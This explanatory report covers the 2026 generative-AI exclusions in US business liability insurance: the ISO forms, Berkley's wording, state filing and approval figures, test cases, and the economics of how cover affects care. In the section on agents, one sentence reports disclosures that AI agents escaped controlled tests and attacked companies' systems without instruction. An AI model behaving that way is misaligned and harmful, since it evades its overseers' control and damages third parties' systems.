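# Insurers as regulators of AI: the 2026 liability exclusions and the new AI insurers

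## Why would anyone call insurers regulators of AI?

In 2026 many US insurers gained the right to exclude losses involving artificial intelligence from the liability policies that ordinary businesses buy. Meanwhile, specialist firms such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Corgi were selling separate cover for those losses. Several commentators concluded that insurers, by refusing AI risk or setting terms for it, would govern how companies use AI sooner than legislatures could. The commentators mostly had in mind deployers, businesses that use an AI system in their work or products, rather than the developers that build the models.

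### What the policies pay for

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder is legally responsible for causing to others, and usually for the lawyers who defend the claim. It does not cover the policyholder's own losses. After a fire in a shop, liability insurance pays a customer who was burned, but the owner needs property insurance to cover rebuilding.

The standard liability insurance for businesses is commercial general liability, or CGL. It covers bodily injury, damage to other people's property, personal injury such as slander and libel, and false or misleading advertising, according to *Small Business*, a guide from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state insurance regulators' association. A company whose chatbot defames a competitor would look first to its CGL policy for coverage.

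CGL leaves out many risks, so companies buy other policies to cover them. Errors and omissions cover (E&O) pays for financial loss that faulty professional or technology services cause to clients. A consultant whose AI tool gave a client wrong figures would claim on it. Cyber policies cover damage from hackers and viruses. Directors and officers cover (D&O) protects managers personally when someone sues them over how they ran the organisation. It typically pays legal fees and can cover shareholder suits, as the Nebraska Department of Insurance's *Directors and Officers Liability Policies* (2020) explains. A single AI mistake might fall under two of these policies or under none of them.

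Most of this wording predates generative AI and does not mention it. A policy that neither includes nor excludes AI losses may still cover them, and the dispute over exclusions is about this "silent cover". Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that existing cyber and general liability policies already cover many AI risks.

Every insurer faces two problems: moral hazard, where policyholders take less care once someone else pays for their losses, and adverse selection, where the riskiest buyers want insurance most and the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, surveyed business customers in six countries and found more demand for cover among firms that used generative AI often or had already suffered a severe failure with it. This fits adverse selection but does not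 prove it, because heavy users have more to lose and an insurer can ask about past failures.

The idea of insurers as regulators comes from the usual remedies for these problems. An insurer can attach conditions to its cover to keep a policyholder careful, and the Geneva Association lists several for AI: mandatory model audits, third-party certification, reporting duties and restrictions on use. These conditions resemble the requirements of a government licensing regime.

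### How new wording reaches a customer

Insurers usually add an exclusion through an endorsement, a form attached to a policy that changes what it covers. Few insurers draft all their own forms. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard ones that most US commercial insurers use. The states regulate insurance, so a licensed insurer has to file a new form with each state's insurance department before, or shortly after, using it.

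How much scrutiny that involves varies enormously. NAIC's *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024) distinguishes three systems:

- **Prior approval.** The insurer files the form and waits for consent. In many states silence counts as consent after a fixed period, which is 30 days in New York and 90 in North Carolina.
- **File and use.** The insurer must file before using the form but needs no specific approval. The department can still disapprove it afterwards. Ohio works this way.
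- **Use and file.** The insurer starts using the form and files it later, within 30 days for commercial policies in Indiana and within 10 in Missouri.

South Dakota exempts commercial forms from filing, and several other states waive some or all of the requirements for large commercial buyers. "Surplus lines" insurers, which take business that licensed insurers will not, do not have to file their forms in Texas, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Commercial general liability insurance*. When a news report says that a state "approved" an AI exclusion, the state may have deliberately decided to allow it, or may only have failed to object within a month.

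Insurers can adopt standard forms even faster. In Oregon, an insurer that has authorised a rating organisation (a body such as ISO) to file on its behalf adopts the organisation's approved forms automatically. An insurer that wants to opt out or delay must make a filing, according to the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Rating organization form adoption*. Anyone can download insurers' filings from SERFF, the regulators' electronic system, and Big I New York's *How to Search for Insurance Carrier Filings Using SERFF* explains how.

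The change takes effect for a customer when the policy renews, normally once a year. New York's statute, *Commercial lines insurance; cancellation and renewal provisions* (New York State Senate, 2022), keeps a policy on its old terms unless the insurer sends the policyholder and its broker written notice of a new exclusion. The notice must describe the change in plain terms and normally go out 60 to 120 days before the policy expires, though the minimum is 30 days for excess policies and very large businesses. If the insurer sends the notice only after the policy expires, it must provide coverage on the old terms for another full policy period.

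Courts in other states have reached similar results without such a detailed statute. *Beginning Again* (Skidmore, 2025) collects rulings from Alabama, Arkansas, Florida and Minnesota under which an insurer may have to honour the earlier terms if it fails to point out a reduction in cover. Mentioning the change is not always enough. The State Bar of Michigan describes a case in which an insurer sent a cover letter and a brochure, and the court found both inadequate, partly because the twelve-page brochure mentioned the new exclusion only once, without emphasis.

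These protections do little more than delay an exclusion. Mondaq's *New York Statutory Remedy Limited to a Single Policy Period* describes a 2023 case in which an insurer added a hedge fund exclusion in 2018 and relied on it to deny coverage for a lawsuit in 2020. The policyholder objected that it had never received proper notice. The appeal court limited the remedy to one policy period, reasoning that anything longer would amount to "perpetual coverage". Texas's notice rules do not apply to surplus lines insurers.

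When a new exclusion starts to affect claims also depends on whether the policy is "occurrence" or "claims-made". An occurrence policy covers injury that happens while it is in force, even if the victim sues years later, while a claims-made policy covers only claims made during the policy period. A business with occurrence cover in 2025 therefore keeps whatever silent AI cover it had for that year's injuries. Under a claims-made policy, a new exclusion can remove cover for a claim over something the company did before the exclusion existed.

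### From exclusion to regulation

*The coverage gap*, an article that the newsletter AI Central had published by 6 April 2026, contains the regulatory argument in its simplest form. It runs as follows:

1. The outputs of AI systems create legal liability for the companies that deploy them.
2. Insurers can absorb a large loss at one company, but they cannot price a fault in a widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once.
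3. They therefore exclude AI losses from standard policies.
4. An exclusion binds when the policy renews. It needs no legislation, no enforcement agency and no court ruling.
5. Public AI laws, meanwhile, are late or stuck in disputes.
6. So insurers regulate AI before governments do.

AI Central based its article on insurers' requests to exclude AI damages and on ISO's new standard forms. More than two weeks later, on 23 April, the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. This strengthened step 3 considerably, though insurers that are allowed to exclude AI damages may not do so. AIG, one of the insurers that had asked, told regulators it had no plans to use its wording immediately.

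Not all the examples behind step 1 are liability losses. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was seeking more than $110 million from Google after an AI-generated search summary wrongly reported that the state attorney general was suing the company. That is the kind of liability claim CGL exists to cover. Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had invented, which is also a liability, though a tiny one. But the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million of its own money because fraudsters used deepfakes of its staff on a video call. No liability policy would have replaced that money, with or without an AI exclusion. The case also doesn't fit AI Central's description of harm with no human decision in the causal chain, since Arup's employees approved the transfer.

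Step 4 also needs qualifying. AI Central wrote that the exclusion reaches customers "with no separate notification of reduced protection". In New York, an exclusion added that way would not take effect on schedule, and the court rulings above suggest similar limits elsewhere. Although the process is quick and obscure and no legislature votes on an exclusion, a public official in many states can block one.

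The bigger difficulty is that the list never states the premise that an exclusion regulates AI only if losing cover changes how a company behaves. *The coverage gap* names no company that changed its behaviour. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, suggested a mechanism when the exclusions were still only requests. Companies facing uninsured AI losses would want clear safety standards, because standards would give insurers the confidence to offer cover again. Riedenstein expected AI adoption to slow in the meantime, and did not think insurers could entirely replace regulators.

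### Regulation by withdrawal

Gregory Allen, a former senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". He calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, and complains that insurers are regulating by withdrawing cover. By his account, insurers in earlier cases eventually offered cover in exchange for good practice. With AI, most have so far only excluded it, without telling companies what they would have to do to get the cover back.

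Allen's leading example is the 2012 effort by the United States and its European allies to stop tankers from carrying Iranian crude. They used sanctions to cut the ships off from protection and indemnity insurance, which pays for spills, collisions and damage to ports. Nearly all major oil terminals refuse ships without it, so tankers carrying Iranian oil could not unload. Their owners stopped taking the cargo, and Iran's exports plummeted without anyone having to board a ship.

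Two features of the 2012 tanker case do not carry over easily to AI. First, ports checked for insurance and turned away tankers without it, whereas no one inspects a company's liability policy before it switches on a chatbot. Allen answers that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot show the relevant insurance, and where customers ask about AI cover specifically, the comparison holds up well. Second, the US and European governments withdrew the insurance to achieve a goal of their own, so they were the regulators and insurance was their tool.

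Companies also routinely operate with exclusions in their policies. The Texas Department of Insurance gives the example of a builder whose new garage roof collapses on the owner's car. The builder's CGL policy may pay for the car but not the roof, because the roof is the builder's own work. A standard policy also will not pay to recall a faulty product. Builders and manufacturers keep working despite these exclusions. Whether an uninsured activity stops depends on how large the possible loss is, whether separate cover exists, and who requires proof of it. The activity is therefore "effectively prohibited" for some companies but clearly not for others.

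Even by Allen's own account, most of the effect was still to come when the report was published in 2026. Allen accepts that the blanket policies then in force generally covered AI, and expects this to change as policies are renewed. The report also addresses whether insurers are legitimate regulators, since they answer to no electorate and need not weigh any public interest beyond their own losses. Allen replies that statutes have often been politically impossible to pass or outdated by the time they took effect, so the realistic alternative to private rules may be no rules.

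Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers of AI systems, funded the report, which discloses this. Fathom therefore has a stake in one of the report's four recommendations, that governments license such verifiers, known as independent verification organisations. The report's diagnosis supports this recommendation, because it treats insurers' inability to see how their customers use AI as the most fundamental obstacle to cover, and a verifier would remove that obstacle. The diagnosis may well be correct, and the Geneva Association also counts this lack of visibility among the serious problems.

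### Three meanings of "regulate"

Writers on this subject slide between different claims when they call insurers regulators, and the claims need different evidence.

An insurer may *stop* an activity, as in the tanker case, but only if the company cannot or will not continue without cover. The evidence for this in AI would be projects that companies dropped, or never started, because nobody would insure them.

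An insurer may instead *set a price* on the activity. The company can keep using AI but pays more if its use is riskier, which gives it a reason to make that use safer. This works only if the insurer can tell careful deployers from careless ones and charge them differently. A flat surcharge on all AI users would discourage AI use in general without rewarding companies that test their systems.

An insurer may also *set standards*, by making cover depend on particular precautions and checking that the customer has taken them. In one early example, an insurer adds its own check to a government's rule. QBE offers an endorsement that covers fines under the European Union's AI Act if the policyholder shows it complies with the Act's governance framework, as AI Central reports in *The coverage gap*.

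A blanket exclusion might achieve the first of these, but it cannot achieve the last, because it takes the same cover away from a company that tests its chatbot every week as from one that has never tested its chatbot.

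## What did the 2026 exclusions take out of business policies?

Most reporting on the exclusions concerns three endorsements from ISO, all with a January 2026 edition date. ISO's parent, Verisk, wrote them after insurers asked for a way to handle generative AI, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big "I", the US association of independent insurance agents. Apart from a definition, the forms provide only that the insurance does not apply to certain kinds of harm "arising out of" generative AI.

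### The three ISO forms

A standard CGL policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, slander and copyright infringement in an advertisement. Some businesses also buy separate cover for harm from products they have sold or work they have finished. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reprints the three forms, which cut different parts of this cover:

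| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes, if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | CGL | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed operations cover | Bodily injury and property damage |

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas, and falsely tells someone else that the owner of a rival shop is a convicted fraudster. If the shop's policy includes CG 40 48, the insurer still pays for the customer's injuries but not for the rival's libel suit. If the policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer pays for neither.

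All three forms are optional, so each insurer decides whether to use them and for which customers. PropertyCasualty360 describes them as a way to "clarify" that ISO's liability policies never contemplated generative AI, but also accepts that adding one will generally reduce cover, because nothing excluded these losses before. A business with an older policy could use this to argue that it had silent cover, meaning that its policy covered these losses without naming them.

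ISO defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", of which text, images, audio, video and code are only examples. Verisk took the definition from government and NAIC sources. People in the field usually distinguish generative AI, which produces new material, from AI that sorts data or makes decisions, but the words "or responses" make that distinction less clear. *The coverage gap* treats the definition as broad enough to include automated decision-making tools, a reading that is at least arguable.

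The uncertainty affects the kind of loss insurers fear most. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera system that passes an entire defective production run, so that one error leads to thousands of identical claims. Such a system may only label each item "pass" or "fail". If that label is a "response", CG 40 47 excludes harm from much ordinary machine learning. Otherwise, the insurer must still cover the mass loss in the example, even with the exclusion in the policy.

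### Berkley's wording and AIG's filing

The US insurer W. R. Berkley went much further with an exclusion for directors and officers, E&O and fiduciary liability policies, the last of which cover people who manage employee benefit plans. It bars claims tied to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. It also bars claims over a company's statements about AI and alleged breaches of AI laws, according to Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who represent policyholders. Its definition of AI starts from "any machine-based system" that draws inferences to meet an objective, which would include a spam filter as well as generative AI.

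The word "alleged" matters because a liability insurer usually has to defend its customer against a lawsuit even when the accusations are false. CSIS points out that under Berkley's wording, a company can lose its cover because a plaintiff wrongly claims that the company used AI. ISO left "alleged" out of its AI forms but used it in the assault and human trafficking exclusions released in the same batch, so the omission looks deliberate. Under CG 40 47, a company that can show no generative AI was involved should get its cover back.

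The exclusions also differ in whose use of AI they apply to. Berkley's wording applies to use "by any person or entity", and ISO's forms do not mention a user. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a narrower exclusion from an actual policy, which applies only to use "by the 'insured'". But that exclusion applies to any claim "in any way involving" such use, which is broader than ISO's "arising out of". Two policies with AI exclusions can therefore treat the same claim differently.

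AIG filed for an exclusion that it had no immediate plans to use. It told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims from it would probably increase. The filing gave AIG the option to exclude AI later, but a count of filings gives it the same weight as one from an insurer that intends to exclude AI from every policy at the next renewal.

### Caps and quieter cuts

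An insurer that does not want to exclude AI outright can instead set a sublimit, a cap on one kind of loss that is lower than the policy's overall limit. Suppose a company has a $10 million cyber policy with a $500,000 sublimit for AI losses. Its customer service AI leaks personal records, and the resulting claims come to $4 million. The insurer pays $500,000, and the company pays the other $3.5 million.

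CSIS reports that insurers are adding such caps to cyber and E&O policies, often at a small fraction of the overall limit. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes both sublimits and exclusions in cyber, directors and officers, and professional indemnity (E&O) policies. A buyer who searches a renewal only for "AI exclusion" may miss a cap. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing cover through definitions, revised base forms and application questions.

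Some gaps in cover for AI risks did not come from the 2026 exclusions. The Geneva Association, adapting work by the broker Aon, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". The comparison is poor evidence that insurers are retreating from AI, though CSIS presents it that way. The Geneva Association published it in October 2025, before the ISO forms took effect. Many of the excluded combinations were also never on offer, such as employment practices insurance that covers patent suits. Cover for injury and property damage under CGL, which CG 40 47 removes, was still marked "Available".

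### Published, filed, approved, attached

A customer loses cover only when an underwriter attaches an exclusion to that customer's policy. Before that, ISO publishes a form, an insurer files it or its own version with a state, and the state approves the filing or lets the deadline for objecting pass. Reports on the spread of the exclusions often confuse these steps.

ISO published its AI exclusion forms in July 2025, and insurers began filing them a month later. CSIS counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. Rosanes reports the most detailed figures in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. They come from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 filing records across 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025. These are state-level records, so an insurer that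 files in 40 states appears at least 40 times. The average is about 80 records per jurisdiction, which is consistent with a few dozen large groups filing almost everywhere.

Insuraviews, a firm that analyses insurers' filings, also found that a few insurers made most of the AI exclusion filings in data up to 21 April. Seven made over 60 percent of them, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28 percent, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. About 40 percent of the filings were for umbrella and excess policies, which start paying when a company has used up its ordinary liability cover. A company might therefore keep AI cover for the first million dollars of a claim and have none above that.

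**Approval rates** are less certain. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites The Information's finding that regulators approved over 80 percent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. Insuraviews, whose data end two days before The Information's story, found that regulators had approved just over 41 percent of filings and disapproved under 1 percent. More than half of its filings had neither outcome, probably because many were still pending, and The Information may have counted those differently. Both sources indicate that regulators seldom refused. Insuraviews found that when regulators did refuse, they objected to overly broad wording, missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI, clauses removing the insurer's duty to defend, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

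Insurers do not appear to have won approval for AI liability exclusions in every state. Trades Coverage found no exclusion on record in Minnesota. Its data leave out surplus lines insurers, but these generally don't need approval. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026), published a month before that count, opens by claiming approval in all 50 states but gives no source. LaPorte is chief marketing officer of the security company Morphisec.

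An exclusion affects policyholders when an insurer attaches it to their policy, and there is very little data on how often insurers do this. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) bases its headline on 2,369 records "already in force", a figure from the Trades Coverage count. But a record in force means that an insurer may use the form in that state. The insurer may have attached it to every policy it sells there or to none. The count also includes umbrella, package and E&O policies.

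Other adoption figures are no better. PYMNTS repeats an estimate that ISO forms underlie about 82 percent of US property and casualty policies, but that measures how widely insurers use ISO's wording in general, not how many use the AI exclusions. Testudo's co-founder, George Lewin-Smith, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells cover to businesses that have lost theirs, so it had a commercial interest in predicting wide use.

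Some insurers have adopted the exclusion forms, but Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write them, did not know how many when Insurance Journal published *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* in July 2026. The broker Gallagher reports in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is "beginning to appear" on CGL policies, and Haynes Boone's example came from a real policy. In May, Crawford (2026) noted in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that not all insurers had adopted the forms.

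Insurers have good reasons to file a form and then not use it. Big "I" calls a filing a "back-pocket tool" because the insurer gets approval early and may then use the form only on high-risk accounts. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make policies harder to sell, and that some insurers might prefer to charge extra for AI risk. By December 2026, almost every annual policy had come up for renewal since the ISO forms became available, although often before the insurer had permission to use them in that state. State filing systems hold forms, not customers' policies, so a proper count of policies with the exclusions would have to come from insurers or the large brokers.

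### Three cases against the wordings

Reporting on the exclusions repeatedly cites the same three cases: Wolf River Electric's suit against Google, Air Canada's chatbot and the Arup fraud. Tested against these cases, the new forms remove surprisingly little cover.

Wolf River's claim is for defamation, so it belongs under Coverage B. The company alleges that Google's false summary cost it $25 million in sales in 2024 as customers cancelled contracts. But the standard CGL form excludes most personal and advertising injury by a company whose business is internet search, so Google would have had no cover under that form even before ISO introduced its AI exclusions. Large technology companies often arrange other cover anyway. CSIS notes that Google has used a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent, for some of its platform liability.

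The result would be different for an ordinary business. If a roofing company's chatbot had told customers that Wolf River was facing a state lawsuit, the roofing company's CGL policy would probably have paid for the defence and any damages. Either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove that cover. CG 35 08 would not affect it, because that endorsement does not deal with defamation.

A tribunal made Air Canada pay C$812 because its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A CGL policy would not have covered the claim in 2023 and would not cover it now, because the passenger was not hurt, no property was damaged, and nobody was defamed. The ISO forms therefore removed no coverage for it. A claim like this would normally fall under E&O, where Berkley's wording would exclude it, although the sum is far too small for any large company to claim.

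Arup lost its own money, so the policies that might cover the loss are crime insurance and cyber insurance. CSIS believes most companies do not carry crime insurance. Cyber insurers have indicated that they still cover fraudulent transfers prompted by deepfakes, according to Big "I"'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*. But if shareholders sued a company's directors for failing to prevent such a fraud, Berkley's exclusion could apply because the fraudsters used AI, whereas an exclusion limited to the insured's own use of AI would not.

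*The coverage gap* claims that no human decision lay in the causal chain. That is wrong for Arup, and it isn't really true of the other two cases either. Google's managers chose to show generated summaries to people searching for a company, and Wolf River's customers then decided to cancel. Air Canada's passenger decided to buy a ticket, and the airline decided to refuse him the discount. It is true in both cases, however, that nobody at Google or Air Canada checked the particular statement before a member of the public relied on it.

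### How much AI is enough?

A policyholder may lose cover even if human decisions contributed to the loss, because courts in many states read "arising out of" to require only some causal connection, so AI need not be the main cause. But courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly and to resolve unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it, which would favor the policyholder in a dispute over an AI exclusion.

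If a building contractor uses AI for only one estimate or design decision on a job, and that work contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply, Matt Levin of Trades Coverage told Rosanes. In a white paper, the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells AI-assisted investigation software, describe a similar problem. If a company uses AI to investigate a workplace accident, and a faulty conclusion contributes to another injury, the insurer may argue that the injury arose out of generative AI.

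Some brokers doubt that anyone can separate AI's part in a loss from the other causes. Nick Studer, who runs the risk business of the broker Marsh, said of AI that simply changes an existing risk, "It will be impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways". Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh's clients are the companies that buy insurance, so it naturally dislikes exclusions, but the practical point is strong, because an insurer would have to work out how a drawing or an email was produced, possibly years later, when the employee who produced it may not remember using AI.

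No leading court decision had addressed the new exclusions by July 2026. McMullin expects the first disputes to be over E&O and directors and officers policies, and the pattern of AI litigation supports her. A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal found that patent claims made up 11.9 percent of AI lawsuits and copyright claims 11.2 percent. Standard CGL policies do not cover patent infringement, and they cover copyright infringement only in the policyholder's advertising, so much of the AI litigation so far would have fallen outside CGL even without the new exclusions. In October, Doyle described claims to date as "very limited".

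Lawyers for policyholders are ready to make a more ambitious argument, that a very broad AI exclusion makes the cover "illusory". Under this doctrine, which varies by state, a court may refuse to enforce an exclusion that leaves the customer with practically nothing for the premium. Harrington's *AI exclusions* illustrates the problem by replacing "artificial intelligence" with "computers" in Berkley's wording. A policy that excluded every loss involving a computer would be close to useless, and AI is spreading into everyday software.

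The argument is currently weak against CG 40 47. A shop with that form on its policy is still covered when a customer slips on a wet floor, and such accidents are a large part of why it bought CGL. The argument is much stronger against an E&O policy with Berkley's exclusion, sold to a consultancy that uses AI on every project, because almost every claim the consultancy could face would involve AI. Lam replies on behalf of the insurers that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to cover such customers at all. That explains why insurers want some limit, but it does not justify one this broad.

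### Agents, and the turn in Britain

Insurers' next round of drafting is about AI agents, systems that take actions such as moving files or making payments as well as answering questions. Saini reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents escaped controlled tests and attacked companies' systems without instruction, and that analysts are unsure how traditional policy definitions apply to such losses. Insuraviews found that insurers' definitions of generative AI increasingly include autonomous agents alongside language models and image generators.

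ISO's definition probably includes most agents already, because they run on models that generate text or code. But naming agents explicitly prevents a policyholder from arguing that the harm came from something the agent did, not from any "content or responses" it created. The change may matter less for CGL policies than it seems to, because the standard form covers damage to tangible property and does not count electronic data as tangible. If an agent wiped a customer's files, the claim would usually fall under the deployer's cyber or E&O policy.

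Insuraviews' presenters expect AI exclusions to split into two types, as cyber exclusions did. They expect some to stay absolute and others to restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and that can be audited. Under the second type, a company could regain cover by keeping proper records of what its AI systems do, which would be a real change from the 2026 forms.

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some UK insurers were replacing implied AI cover across major commercial lines with affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses. US insurers were still concentrating on exclusions. CFC, a specialist insurer in London, had added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June.

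Affirmative wording, which lists the AI losses a policy covers, avoids disputes over whether a policy that doesn't mention AI covers them. But it doesn't necessarily widen cover, because the insurer also decides which losses to leave out. Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* describes an endorsement to AXA XL's cyber policies for businesses that develop their own generative models. The endorsement covers corrupted training data, failure to get permission to use material, and certain regulatory violations. It doesn't help a shop that rents a chatbot from another company.

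The divide is also not simply between British and American companies. AXA XL sells its endorsement worldwide, and its parent, AXA, is one of the most frequent filers of AI exclusions in the United States.

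## Does being insured, or refused insurance, make a company more careful?

Whether an insurer excludes AI or explicitly covers it at a company's next renewal, the effect on the company's care depends on how much of any harm the company would have to pay for without insurance. Economists therefore start with an uninsured company and ask how careful the threat of a lawsuit makes it.

### Liability alone

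Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company spends x on precautions. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes the total cost, x + p(x)h. At that level, one more dollar of precaution prevents one dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability, a company must pay for all the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. If it can afford to pay, it bears this same total cost, so it chooses the best level of care out of self-interest.

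Suppose a company runs a chatbot that advises customers on handling industrial chemicals. Each year, there is a 4 percent chance that a bad answer causes $10 million of harm. For $150,000 a year, the company can have a chemist review risky answers before customers see them, which cuts the chance to 1 percent. Expected harm falls from $400,000 a year to $100,000. That reduction is twice what the chemist costs, so a solvent company without insurance would hire one.

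Many accident cases are decided under negligence rules instead, and the company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court would accept employing the chemist as sufficient care, a company that does so owes nothing even when an accident happens. Employing the chemist then removes the whole risk of paying damages, compared with only three-quarters of it under strict liability.

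### Too little to lose

A company is "judgment-proof" when its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause, because a court cannot collect money the company does not have. If the chatbot company has only $2 million, a $10 million accident costs its owners no more than a $2 million one. The chemist would then save them only 3 percent of $2 million, or $60,000, so they would not spend $150,000 on the chemist.

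In this example, a company needs at least $5 million at stake before the chemist is worth the money. A negligence rule lowers the threshold to $3.75 million, because the chemist then removes the full 4 percent risk, but the $2 million company still falls below it.

Owners may also have more at stake than their company's present assets. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout reviews research by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits too. (Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC but did the research before joining and without its funding.) If the owners of the $2 million company expect future profits worth another $4 million, they have $6 million to lose and will hire the chemist. But Evans and Gilpatric also find that when a company is more likely to fail from poor profits than from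 a lawsuit, it takes even less care than its assets would suggest, because spending on safety brings that failure closer. Many AI start-ups that are burning through their investors' money are probably in this position.

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. Without the chemist, a fair premium for $10 million of cover is $400,000 a year, and $320,000 of that covers harm the owners would never have had to pay for. Even if the insurer lowers the premium to fully reflect the chemist's effect on risk, the company pays $250,000 a year, $100,000 for the policy and $150,000 for the chemist, compared with an expected loss of $80,000 if it buys neither. Shavell concludes that such a company buys cover only if its owners dislike risk enough, and that owners who care only about average returns never buy it.

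The companies that insurance could help most to become more careful are therefore among the least likely to want it. Something else has to make them buy it, such as a law or a large customer that requires proof of insurance.

### What cover does to care

Early lawmakers distrusted liability insurance because they feared moral hazard, the risk that insured people would take less care, and the Soviet Union banned it. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) quotes the legal scholar André Tunc, who says that people in the early nineteenth century would have considered such insurance immoral.

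Suppose the solvent chatbot company buys $10 million of cover at a premium that stays the same whether or not it employs a chemist. An accident now costs it nothing, so hiring a chemist would save it no money, and it leaves the post empty. Silent cover for AI has much the same effect, because an insurer that never asked how a customer uses AI cannot charge less for careful use.

In practice, an insured company usually still saves something by preventing harm. A claim may raise next year's premium, and insurance does not bring back customers who have lost confidence in the company. Trout's review finds that this pressure from customers does most to make a company careful when the victims are its own customers, who can buy elsewhere. It helps much less when the victims are strangers, such as a business that someone else's chatbot defames.

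### The insurer's tools

A **deductible** leaves the first part of each loss with the policyholder. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 percent to 7 percent. Full cover costs $10,000, because a fully insured buyer would not take the precaution. A buyer may well prefer $60,000 of cover, which costs only $4,200 because the buyer still has $40,000 at risk, takes the precaution, and so gets a lower rate per dollar of cover.

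Deductibles work less well for the chatbot company. Hiring the chemist for $150,000 is worthwhile only if the company bears at least $5 million of the loss itself. With a $250,000 deductible, the chemist is worth $7,500 to the company, and a company with $2 million could not pay a $5 million deductible. Trout cites research on health insurance to argue that even small deductibles can affect behaviour more than their size suggests, but a company deciding whether to spend $150,000 is likely to calculate whether the chemist is worth the money.

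A **risk-based premium** avoids this problem. If the insurer can verify that the chemist is at work, it can cut the premium from $400,000 to $100,000. Both companies then save $300,000 by hiring one, as long as they hold the policy:

| Cover for the AI loss | What the chemist saves a solvent company | What the chemist saves a company with $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000: hires | $60,000: does not hire |
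| Full, at a flat premium | Nothing: does not hire | Nothing: does not hire |
| Full, at a premium that reflects verified risk | $300,000: hires | $300,000: hires |

The last row depends on **monitoring**. Insurers can easily check whether a factory has installed a safety device, but Shavell notes that behaviour is much harder to observe, such as how well a power company trains the operators of a nuclear plant. Similarly, an insurer can verify that a company employs a chemist, but would struggle to tell whether the chemist reads the answers or approves them without reading.

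Monitoring by insurers can change behaviour. A US study that Trout cites found that drivers who let their insurer track them, in return for a possible discount, became 30 percent safer. Those drivers were safer than average to begin with, so the result may not apply to companies that would rather not be watched.

An insurer can also make the chemist a **condition of cover** and refuse to pay if it discovers after an accident that there wasn't one. Shavell shows that this gives a solvent company as good an incentive as a lower premium. The incentive is weaker for the $2 million company, which by breaking the condition risks only a 4 percent chance of losing $2 million, an expected loss of $80,000 a year. It may buy the policy, go without the chemist and hope there is no accident. If there is one, the insurer pays nothing, which hurts the victims as well as the company.

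The insurer can avoid that by checking for a chemist before it sells the policy and refusing any company without one. Refusal affects how careful a company is only if the company needs the policy for something, such as winning a contract.

### Regulation or damage control?

The best-known case for insurers as regulators is *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they argue that insurers often know more about risk than governments do. Agencies inspect a small sample of what they regulate, and courts see only the evidence the parties bring. Insurers question every applicant, survey sites, pool their claims data, and lose money when they misjudge a risk.

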